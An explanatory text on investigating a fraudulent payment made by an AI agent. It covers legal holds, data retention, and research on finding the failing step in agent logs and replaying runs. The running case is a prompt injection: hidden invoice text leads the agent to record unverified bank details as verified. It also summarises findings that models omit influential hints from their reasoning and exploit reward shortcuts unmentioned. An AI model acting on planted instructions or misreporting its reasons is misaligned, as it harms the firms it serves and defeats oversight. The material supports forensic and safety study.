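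The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer lawfully deleted the heating agent's logs after 30 days and the insurer asks for them on day 90. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer with no logs left can argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. Accepting that argument would reward short retention. The insurer would then rely on Article 10(4), which requires the court to presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure and the defect or link is at least likely. Missing logs make proof difficult, but the insurer would still need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar failures in other homes.

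### Legal holds and lost records in American courts

In the United States, a party must preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, even if nobody has sued. A company then issues a legal hold, an instruction to staff to keep everything relevant and suspend automatic deletion. Under English procedure, lawyers must also tell their clients, once litigation is in prospect, to preserve electronic documents that a retention policy would otherwise delete.

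The wholesaler's duty to preserve records probably began on 11 May, because by then it had lost $240,000, still owed a supplier, and could easily foresee a dispute with an insurer or the installer. A good hold would cover the trace, the separately stored text, the settings history, the agent's memory and the system prompt in force on 2 March. The hold notice would also go to the engineer who changes the settings and prompts. The wholesaler should write to the provider, the email host and the installer on the same day, because its own hold doesn't bind them.

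Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court may do when electronic records are lost. It applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the records, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace them through further discovery. The wholesaler had no duty to preserve its records at the time of the 1 April deletion, because nobody yet expected a dispute, but it probably did by the 2 September deletion. Even then, records from the bank, the email host or the installer could replace the invoice and the transfer, so the rule might cover only the loss of the assembled input and the limit check.

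The sanctions depend on harm and intent. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear how the wholesaler lost the trace. The court may presume that the lost record was unfavourable, or dismiss the case, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Before the rule changed in 2015, some federal courts allowed this presumption for negligence alone. If the engineer forgot about the automatic deletion, the wholesaler would escape the most severe sanctions, but it might still lose because it can't prove its claim.

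A company that knows its records are deleted automatically has a weak excuse for losing them. During litigation over its app store, Google let employees decide which internal chats to keep, and its system deleted the rest after 24 hours. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats, and the jury in Epic Games' case was later told it could infer that the missing ones would have been unfavourable to Google.

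The duty to preserve a record is separate from the duty to hand it over. In a lawsuit, a party can demand relevant records from its opponent and subpoena them from outsiders such as the model provider. An insurer still adjusting a claim usually has neither power, so it depends on the policy's conditions on documents and cooperation. Those conditions bind the insured wholesaler but not its installer or model provider.

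### The ChatGPT logs

*New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how broad a preservation order can be. The Times sued in 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. The Times and other publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence, but OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete.

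OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had no part in the case. Users confide medical, legal and family matters to ChatGPT, and most of those conversations had nothing to do with newspaper articles. The publishers replied that evidence was disappearing every day, and that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. The district judge upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero-retention contracts.

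The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million but later resisted handing over all of it. The court ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and the district judge affirmed that order in January 2026.

The publishers couldn't know in advance which conversations mattered, so they could argue for keeping nearly all of them. The records relevant to an insurance claim over one payment are usually easier to identify. The wholesaler can give its provider the date, the account and the identifiers of three model calls, and preserving those calls would affect hardly anyone else's privacy. A broad demand would be easier to justify if the insurer argued that the same model had failed in the same way for hundreds of other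 customers. Those customers' logs would be useful evidence about model error, but the customers have no part in the dispute.

### Data protection and the choice of a period

Under the storage limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for using the data requires. The wholesaler's traces contain personal data, such as employees' messages, the names of suppliers' staff and the accounts of self-employed traders, although information about limited companies doesn't count. The wholesaler therefore has to state why it keeps the traces and for how long. The possibility of a dispute is a weak reason to keep everything forever, but a much better reason to keep payment records through a defined claims period.

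The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, which helps companies with high-risk systems. The wholesaler probably can't rely on it, since its agent isn't high-risk. Its position improves once there is a real dispute, because the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The employee who told the agent to hurry therefore couldn't have that message deleted in June.

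The main reasons to keep traces for a long time are that losses can be discovered late and lawsuits can follow years after a loss. Old traces also let an investigator see whether the agent had skipped the call-back before, on legitimate invoices. But a large archive attracts thieves, exposes staff to monitoring and gives the company's opponents more to demand in litigation. Storage cost is a weaker objection for this kind of agent. If each trace takes a megabyte and the wholesaler processes 1,000 invoices a month, ten years of traces take up 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. For an agent that records video of a screen all day, storage cost could determine how long the company keeps the records.

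A common compromise is to delete most traces after a short period but keep them longer when someone flags an incident. This keeps the archive small and gives the company a specific reason for each record it holds longer. In the timeline above, it would preserve the wholesaler's own trace if someone flagged the incident between 11 May and 2 September. The provider's copy would still be lost, because it was deleted before there was an incident to flag.

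The wholesaler could do better by flagging risky events as well as known incidents. Its software can recognise a first payment to new bank details as it happens, and these are a small share of all payments. A rule to keep the full trace of each one for several years, with a hash stored outside the company, would have preserved the run of 2 March before anyone suspected fraud. The rule would miss losses that nobody had thought to look for, such as a duplicate payment to the correct account, so the wholesaler should still keep all other traces for longer than suppliers usually take to complain.

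## Finding the failing step by reading the log

An expert who has the full trace of the wholesaler's payment will probably start by reading it to find which component was responsible for the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The component may be the model, a tool, or one of several agents working together. Because the log is fixed, the expert can study what happened but can't test what would have happened otherwise.

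Which step is responsible for the failure depends on what "responsible" means. The invented trace below is based on the disputed payment, but adds another mistake at the start and a short delay before the payment goes out.

| Step | What happened | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the invoice and copies its number wrongly | First error |
| 2 | The agent writes that the new bank details are verified, although nobody has called the supplier | Decisive error |
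| 3 | The agent fetches the purchase order, which shows the old account | |
| 4 | The agent requests the payment, which waits ten minutes in a queue where staff can cancel it | Last chance to prevent the loss |
| 5 | The bank sends the money | |

The wrong invoice number is the first error, but the fraudster would have received the money even if the number had been right. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the loss. If the wholesaler blamed the model's provider for step 2, the provider would point to step 4, where the wholesaler's own staff could still have stopped the payment.

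Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define the decisive error formally. Let τ be a failed run, and let R(τ, t) be the run that results if someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and lets the system continue. Ω equals 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1 }

In the table, R(τ, 1) still fails and R(τ, 2) succeeds, so t* is 2. A person with only the log has to imagine these corrected runs.

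Some failures don't fit the definition. If two independent errors would each have caused the loss on its own, no step qualifies, for the same reason that neither of the two fires passes the but-for test. Omissions don't fit easily either. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks for the earliest change to stored data after which the right result can no longer be reached, and classifies the failure as an omission if there is no such change. The missing call-back is an omission, so a reader has to decide at which step the agent should have made the call.

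Even careful analysts can choose different steps because they are answering different questions. Mahale applied two defensible rules to an artificial four-step chain. One rule was to find the point where the outcome became inevitable, and the other was to find the step whose own action made the difference. The two rules led to different steps on 52 of 60 runs. An expert reporting to an insurer should therefore state which question they are answering.

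### Ways of reading a fixed log

A person or a model can read the whole trace and then name a step as the one that failed. Reading the whole trace makes it possible to connect events at different steps, such as the note at step 2 and the old account at step 3, but details are easy to miss when the trace is long.

Alternatively, the reader can take the steps one at a time, decide after each whether the decisive error has just occurred, and stop at the first yes. This makes the reader examine each step, but the reader must judge step 2 before seeing the purchase order that contradicts it.

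The reader can also search by halves, deciding which half of the trace contains the error and then dividing that half again until one step is left. Searching a trace of 32 steps this way takes only five decisions, but if the first decision is wrong, the search can no longer find the failing step.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of why the task is hard. A group of agents had to find the region with a company's highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024, and wrongly answered "North". A small model, Qwen3-8B, attributed the failure to an obvious code error at step 6 of the log. The real cause was at step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, and the evidence for this appeared only at step 11. Readers can also pick a step that is too late. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a support agent that issues an improper refund after reading a planted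 instruction. The refund call carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier, much as the wholesaler's payment call did.

### Accuracy on Who&When

The usual test of these methods is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Agent-level and step-level accuracy are the shares of logs in which a method identifies the right agent and the right step, respectively. The agent is easier to identify than the step, since one agent may take many steps.

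The benchmark's best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault, achieved by reading the whole log, and 14.2% for identifying the failing step, achieved by reading the log step by step. Each figure is an unweighted average of four results, because the researchers tested automatically generated and hand-crafted logs separately, with and without showing the model the correct answer to the original task. The four step-level results ranged from 7% to about 25%. An adjuster rarely has the equivalent of the correct answer, so the averages include conditions easier than those of a real claim.

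Newer models do considerably better. The table below combines results from Zhang and colleagues, for models that were not given the correct answer, with results from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The automatically generated logs average 9 steps and the hand-crafted ones 29. The two papers tested different selections of logs, so small differences between their results mean little.

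| Reader | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
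| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best results for finding the failing step are 52.4% on short logs and 39.3% on long ones. The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' paper are consistent with a sample of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best result on long logs would be 11 out of 28.

### Staged failures and their labels

Human labels are slow to produce and open to argument. AgenTracer replaced them with labels from experiments. For each failed run, a model that knew the correct answer proposed a correction at each step, and the system continued from there. The earliest step whose correction led to success was labelled decisive. The researchers also took successful runs and corrupted one step. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step decisive. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the researchers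 used to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B.

The trained model was clearly better than much larger ones at naming the agent, but only slightly better at naming the step. On the long logs, its margin over Claude Sonnet 4 is a single log if the set held 58, as the percentages imply. On the short logs, it was slightly behind when neither model was given the correct answer. The labels may also mark an action as a mistake when it wasn't one, because a correction from a model that knows the answer may rescue a run just by supplying useful help.

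Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) staged failures on a larger scale and with tighter control in *Who&When Pro*. They replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, the team kept only the errors that turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the replay was exact because regenerating a whole run, as AgenTracer does, may also change the steps before the inserted error. Nobody has published how often this happens.

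However, inserting an error into a run can leave traces that give away its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, without using the content of the log. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which were given the logs to read, scored between 56% and 59%. Other models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

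On another benchmark, which mixes staged and natural failures, a simple classifier that looked at the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of the staged errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the staged errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The natural failures came mostly from different kinds of task than the staged ones, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an insurer should ask a vendor that advertises 99% accuracy whether it tested its tool on natural failures.

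### How far readers agree

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared readers' judgments of which step was decisive with a measurement. They restarted a coding agent many times from successive points in each of 47 failed runs and recorded how often it succeeded. They treated the step with the largest drop in the success rate as decisive.

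Four OpenAI models read the same runs and gave 188 answers, seven of which named the decisive step. At about two-thirds of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. These figures may understate the models' accuracy, since the measurement is noisy and the researchers used larger samples to confirm the chance of success before and after the drop in only 13 runs. But the models also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of 57 runs, a set that included ten successful runs as a control. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer on 52 of the 57, but they are so closely related that the second model's answer adds little to the first's.

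A person with a software background and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled the same 40 runs. They chose exactly the same answer for 15 of the 30 failed runs. The researchers measured ten of the steps that the person had named and found that the chance of success had not fallen at five of them. One annotator on one kind of task is too little evidence to generalise about human experts, but the result gives no reason to assume that an experienced engineer could identify the failing step by reading the log.

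GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each also found a mistake in eight of the ten control runs, all of which had succeeded. A reader asked to find the mistake in the wholesaler's log may likewise find one whether or not it mattered. The insurer could test for this by giving the same reader a batch of undisputed payments, without saying which payment went wrong. If the reader finds similar faults throughout the batch, its criticism of the disputed payment deserves little weight.

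### Attribution on the balance of probabilities

A reader that names the correct step in 39% of long logs is usually wrong, so its answer alone can't satisfy a burden of proof. The 52% on short logs is slightly above half, but with only 63 logs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 64%. An average over other companies' failures also isn't the probability that a reader is right about this one, because the wholesaler's log may be unusually clear or misleading.

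However, an insurance dispute seldom depends on exactly which step failed. Suppose a well-calibrated expert thinks there is a 35% chance that the decisive step was the agent reading the hidden text, and a 25% chance that it was a later step where the agent acted on that text. Neither step is more likely than not to be the decisive one, but there is a 60% chance that the failure was a prompt injection. *VERSE* (2026), which compared readings of coding logs with re-executed runs, found that reading identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. This is encouraging for adjusters, although the kinds of software bugs don't match the categories used in insurance.

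High accuracy in identifying the responsible agent doesn't help the wholesaler's insurer, because the wholesaler has only one agent. If several companies had supplied agents, the same result could indicate which company to pursue, and 82% accuracy on long logs would be a reasonable basis for sending that company a first letter.

Benchmarks also leave out most of what makes a claim contentious. Each log has a single labelled error, the researchers know that the result was wrong, and nobody gains from a particular answer. In a real claim, the loss may have two effective causes, or it may follow from conduct that was reasonable on the information available. The fault may also lie outside the agent's steps. *TRACE* (2026) stages a failure in which an outdated instruction file gives a vendor-payment limit of $50,000 instead of $25,000. The agent sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department,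 ignoring one field that requires procurement review and another that marks approval as pending. A reader who must name one of the agent's steps will blame the ignored fields, although the failure began when someone did not update the file.

A more basic problem, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, is that someone reading a finished log can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite earlier research on multi-agent failures in which missing or poor checks "appear frequently even in successful runs". If the wholesaler's agent had also skipped the call-back on a hundred genuine invoices, the omission would still breach its instructions, but it would no longer distinguish the fraudulent payment from the others. The hidden text would also be a less likely reason for the omission.

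### The agent's stated reasons

In the wholesaler's trace, the agent wrote before the payment that the amounts matched and the details were verified. Readers rely heavily on this kind of reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game logs, the three models' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. A reader's conclusion from a log may therefore depend on whether the agent's written reasons match the process that produced its action.

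In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they took this as evidence that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. In these cases, the hint appeared about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it.

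The same researchers trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may mention such shortcuts more or less often.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a more favourable result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It tested models with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. When the models used these hints, their written reasoning nearly always showed it. A reasoning trace is thus more dependable for a long calculation than for a simple cue. The wholesaler's hidden line was a simple cue that a model could have followed without mentioning it.

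*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, bears less directly on the question. It took false claims in maths and logic problems and changed only their apparent source. Models explicitly corrected the same claim between 23 and 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as the model's own thought. If "the details are verified" appears in an agent's reasoning, the lack of any later objection is therefore poor evidence that the statement was true.

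Zheng and colleagues compared small open models' answers about failed logs with the results of a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity. On short logs, one seven-billion-parameter model's answers about the failing step were correct 14.3% of the time at best, while the classifier was correct 47.6% of the time. The classifier was trained on labelled logs and may have partly learned where errors usually occur. Even so, the gap suggests that a model's answer can omit information present in its internal activity.

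### Reasons given afterwards

An employee who discovers the loss may ask the same agent why it paid. The answer is weaker evidence than the original reasoning, because the model generates it in a new run, perhaps after an update, and normally has no record of the calculations behind the payment. It has only the text that the scaffolding supplies, so its explanation is another reading of the log and is as likely to be wrong as any other. A leading question, such as "Did the hidden text make you do this?", can also make the model more likely to say yes.

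A model's explanation of what it did can be wrong even when it gives the explanation immediately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal process estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the addition, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

The investigator must also check whether the saved text is the original reasoning or a summary. In 2025, the APIs for OpenAI's and Google's main reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models returned summaries of the reasoning. The wholesaler can save only the text it receives, and a summary may leave out the phrase that matters, such as a reference to an instruction in the invoice.

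### Leads and admissions

Reasoning traces are good leads because they are quick to read, are written at the time of the action, and can point an investigator to a document or setting that nobody would otherwise have checked. If the wholesaler's trace mentioned "the verification notice in the invoice", an adjuster would know to look for text that isn't visible on the page.

Treating an agent's explanations of its own actions as admissions would be a mistake. A person's admission carries weight because people usually know something about their own motives and seldom make false statements against their own interests. Neither reason applies to text from a model. The words "I ignored the call-back rule" may be an accurate description, a plausible continuation of the preceding text, or a repetition of something in the invoice, where an attacker who planted an instruction could also have planted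 the explanation.

A mention of the hidden text in the agent's reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an adjuster starts with an even chance that the hidden text influenced the payment. Suppose an influenced agent mentions the text 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and an uninfluenced agent produces similar words 2% of the time. If the reasoning contains such words, the probability of influence rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.02), or about 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.98), or about 43%. An insurer therefore can't rule out prompt injection just because the agent never mentioned the hidden text.

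The 2% is an assumption, and it matters a great deal because "the details are verified" is such an ordinary phrase. If the agent wrote it on 20% of clean invoices, the same calculation gives only about 56%. The wholesaler can find the real rate by searching its older traces, which is another reason to keep them.

More specific wording would be stronger evidence. If the hidden line contained an invented reference number that appeared nowhere else in the input, and the agent's reasoning repeated it, the agent almost certainly took the number from that line. This would show that the agent used the text, but not that it would have called the supplier without it. Outside records can also confirm or contradict a stated reason, such as a claim that the supplier confirmed the account by telephone. The best way to corroborate the agent's reasoning would be to run it again without the hidden line and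 see whether it still calls the supplier.

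## Testing a cause by running the agent again

Replay means running a recorded episode again, unchanged or with one element altered, to see whether the outcome changes. An expert can use it to test a suspicion that reading the log can't settle.

To attempt an exact reproduction, the expert gives the system its recorded input and checks whether the output matches the record word for word. A match is evidence that the rebuilt system behaves like the original. The expert can also run the agent many times under the same conditions to learn how often it makes the same mistake. In a counterfactual replay, the expert changes one element, such as a document or a decision, and compares the results with those of unchanged runs. Only a counterfactual replay tests a cause, but its result is hard to interpret without knowing how the unchanged agent behaves.

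### Why one rerun proves little

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent pays a certain kind of invoice in 70% of runs, whether or not the invoice contains hidden text. If an engineer removes the text and runs the agent once, there is a 30% chance that it won't pay. The engineer may then wrongly conclude that the text caused the original payment.

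Canale and Soulis (*ReplayRCA*, 2026) measured how often agents recover without help. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and booked damaged stock. They restored 62 failed runs to a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, even though they had selected failures that the agents tended to repeat. An engineer who made an irrelevant change at those steps would have seemed to fix the failure more than a quarter of the time.

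Canale and Soulis therefore compare each proposed correction with a placebo, in which the agent's original action runs through the same procedure. Their score is

repair = (success rate after the correction) − (success rate after the original action)

with five continuations for each rate. In one run, the agent had sent a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Seven models proposed a different email at that step, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, against one out of five with the placebo. Another model proposed a different refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five times after that change, but succeeded three times out of five with its original refund, so the supposed correction made things worse.

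Five runs are enough to detect only a large effect. If a change makes no difference, a result of five successes out of five against one out of five arises by chance about 2% of the time, but three against one arises about 26% of the time. Canale and Soulis discarded 40 of their 143 candidate runs because the outcome was not stable enough when the agent restarted. An adjuster can't discard a claim because the outcome varies between runs, and may have to report that the agent would have paid about half the time.

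A successful correction also doesn't prove that the step it replaced was the original cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score goes up for any action that rescues the run. A supervisor who cancels a payment at the last moment prevents the loss too, whatever led the agent to request it.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, tests the steps of a run one at a time. It starts with a complete record of what the model received, what it did and what each tool returned. The investigator supplies a rule that scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The tool restores the run to a chosen step, makes one change and runs the agent afresh from there. It repeats this many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

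The tool offers five changes. The examples below apply them to Shah's case of the support agent and the improper refund.

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model makes the decision again | The agent reconsiders the refund |
| Force an action | The investigator chooses the action | The agent refuses the refund |
| Replace an observation | A tool returns a different result | The order database shows that the parcel arrived |
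| Edit the context | The model receives a different history | The planted instruction is missing |
| Change the policy | A different model takes over from that step | A newer model decides |

Shah locates the failure by resampling each step in turn while keeping the earlier steps unchanged. Suppose the support agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Resampling the refund call or the confirmation leads to a refund every time, but resampling the decision leads to one in only 40% of runs. Resampling the lookup also gives 40%, because the agent then makes the decision again, so the size of the effect can't distinguish the lookup from the decision.

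Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically significant effect, and calls it the point of commitment. In this invented example, that step is the decision to refund, because the outcome no longer changes after it.

Testing one step at a time doesn't work well when two steps cause a failure only in combination. For those cases, Shah estimates each step's Shapley value, a term from game theory for a contributor's share of a joint result. The estimate averages how much holding a step to its recorded action adds to the probability of failure, over the different orders in which an investigator could hold the steps.

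In Shah's test case, two steps must both go wrong for the run to fail, and the published totals imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. If the investigator resamples both steps, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Holding one step at its bad action raises this to 0.30, and holding both raises it to 1. The first step adds 0.21 if the investigator holds it first and 0.70 if second, which averages 0.455. The second step has the same average by symmetry. Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

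The number of combinations doubles with every step, so a run of 20 steps has more than a million. Shah samples random orders instead of trying every combination and stops when the budget runs out.

Shah validated the tool only on small artificial models with a known answer, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. Shah hasn't shown that it can find the right step in a commercial agent. It still addresses a useful question for an insurer, because resampling shows what the same agent might have done.

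### Corrected steps in CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better action would have made the run succeed. For each step, a model receives the history, the failed step and feedback about the failure, and writes three small corrections. The system then works out the later steps again. The step scores 1 if any correction turns failure into success and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, the system keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

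CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in maths, programming and two kinds of web research. The repairs were usually small, which makes them useful to an engineer, but the method has three weaknesses as evidence of cause.

The score includes recoveries that happen by chance. If an agent recovers in 20% of reruns regardless of the correction, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time. CausalFlow has no placebo correction with which to measure and subtract these chance recoveries. The problem is smaller for programs, which usually run the same way each time, than it would be for an agent that makes fresh decisions after each correction.

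The corrections can also benefit from hindsight, because the model that writes them is given the right answer and told not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one web-research test and 6 on the other. If a correction works only because the model writing it had the answer, it doesn't show that the agent made an avoidable mistake.

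CausalFlow doesn't always run the steps that follow a correction. For the web-research tasks, another model predicts whether the correction would have worked. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs on each test by hand and found that about 91% and 86% were genuine. They describe the maths results as predictions in the main text but as real executions in the appendix. An insurer should ask whether the steps were run or predicted before relying on such a tool, because a prediction is only a model's estimate based on a log.

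### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in their November 2026 position paper that anyone who blames an agent's action on something in its history should test that claim by running the agent again. The investigator restores the agent to the moment before it acted, changes only the suspected item and lets it continue. An estimate would be acceptable in place of a rerun if researchers had validated the estimation method against real reruns. Two AI coders, working from summaries of 41 papers on agent failures, found at most three papers that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent.

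The paper describes four ways to change the history. The investigator can correct an earlier error, attribute the same words to a different source, replace real content with harmless text of equal length, or insert an error that wasn't there. The replacement text is kept to equal length because deleting a long document would also shorten the model's input, which may change its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

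Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want investigators to measure whether the restoration worked. To show why, they saved 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. Hashes confirmed that the saved data was identical, and the five copies always behaved alike. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

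The saved data had omitted the current position in the random number sequence that decided which tools failed. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. An expert who checks only that reruns agree with one another could therefore miss a fault they all share.

No AI model took part in this experiment, and the final result of the task never changed, so the practical effect on real agents is still unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also haven't yet applied their full standard to an agent failure, but they found no published measurement of this kind for Causal Agent Replay or CausalFlow. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise separates whether a reconstructed run is fit for analysis from which step failed. An insurer's expert should answer the first question before giving an opinion on the second.

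### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale shows with a small artificial example that even a perfect rerun can mislead, depending on what happens to the randomness after the changed step. Each of four steps takes the value 0 or 1:

- a0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- a1 is a retrieval, also a coin toss, which affects the outcome.
- a2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- a3 is a tool call that usually copies the retrieval.

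A random number u3 between 0 and 1 determines whether the tool call copies correctly:

a3 = a1 if u3 < q, otherwise a3 = 1 − a1

The outcome is

y = w × a1 + (1 − w) × a3

Mahale sets q to 0.9, so the tool call copies the retrieval 90% of the time, and sets w to 0.5, so the two have equal weight. In the recorded run, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and u3 is 0.770, so y is 1.

The investigator redraws one step and compares the average outcome with the recorded outcome. E means the average over many reruns. The following effects differ only in how the investigator treats the later steps:

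- Fresh effect = E[y, with new random numbers for later steps] − recorded y
- Fixed effect = E[y, with the recorded random numbers for later steps] − recorded y
- Direct effect = E[y, with the recorded actions for later steps] − recorded y
- Mediated effect = fixed effect − direct effect

Mahale calls the first two the marginal total effect and the common-random-numbers total effect. The mediated effect is the part of a step's effect that comes from changing what later steps do.

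With fresh randomness, redrawing the irrelevant a0 also redraws the retrieval and the tool call. Each then has a 50% chance of being 1, so y averages 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval also gives −0.50. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so a larger sample wouldn't help tell them apart.

With fixed randomness, redrawing a0 doesn't change the retrieval or the tool call, so y stays at 1 and the effect is exactly zero. When the investigator redraws the retrieval, it becomes 0 half the time. The tool call copies it because u3 is still 0.770, so y is 0 in those reruns and 1 in the rest. The average of y is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. Fixed randomness therefore distinguishes the retrieval from a0, which had no effect.

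| Step | Role | Fresh effect | Fixed effect | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a2 | Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The direct effect of the retrieval should be interpreted with some caution, because measuring it requires the investigator to keep the tool call at 1 when the retrieval becomes 0, a combination the system would produce only one time in ten.

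### A zero effect can be misleading

If u3 had been 0.95, the tool call would have reversed the retrieval instead of copying it. A retrieval of 1 would give a tool call of 0, a retrieval of 0 would give a tool call of 1, and y would be 0.5 in both cases. Redrawing the retrieval with fixed randomness would therefore have an effect of exactly zero, because the tool call cancels the retrieval's direct effect on the outcome, which is 0.25 in size.

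This happens on about one run in ten. More reruns can't reveal it, because the cancellation is exact. In this chain, the two paths cancel only when they have equal weight, and Mahale doesn't know how common that would be in a real agent.

A measured effect of zero can also mean that the expert never tested a different action. If the model produces the same action every time a step is rerun, the measured effect will be zero however important the step was. An expert who reports no effect should therefore report how often the rerun produced a different action. If it never did, the expert has to force a different action to test whether the step mattered.

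The placebo that Canale and Soulis use is another way to separate the steps, and it doesn't require fixing the random numbers. If the investigator keeps a0 as recorded and redraws everything after it, y averages 0.5, the same as when a0 is redrawn too, so the difference is zero. If the investigator keeps the retrieval at 1 and redraws the tool call, y averages 0.95, compared with 0.5 when the retrieval is redrawn, so the difference is −0.45. This comparison gives the retrieval's average effect, but it can't show what would have happened with the disputed run's random numbers.

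Shah's rule and a search for the largest fixed effect are both defensible, but they disagreed on 52 of 60 draws of this chain. Under Shah's rule, the cause was always the tool call, because it was the last step with any effect, even one as small as −0.05. On those 52 draws, the retrieval had the largest fixed effect. If one company supplied the retrieval and another supplied the payment tool, an expert could blame either company by choosing the rule.

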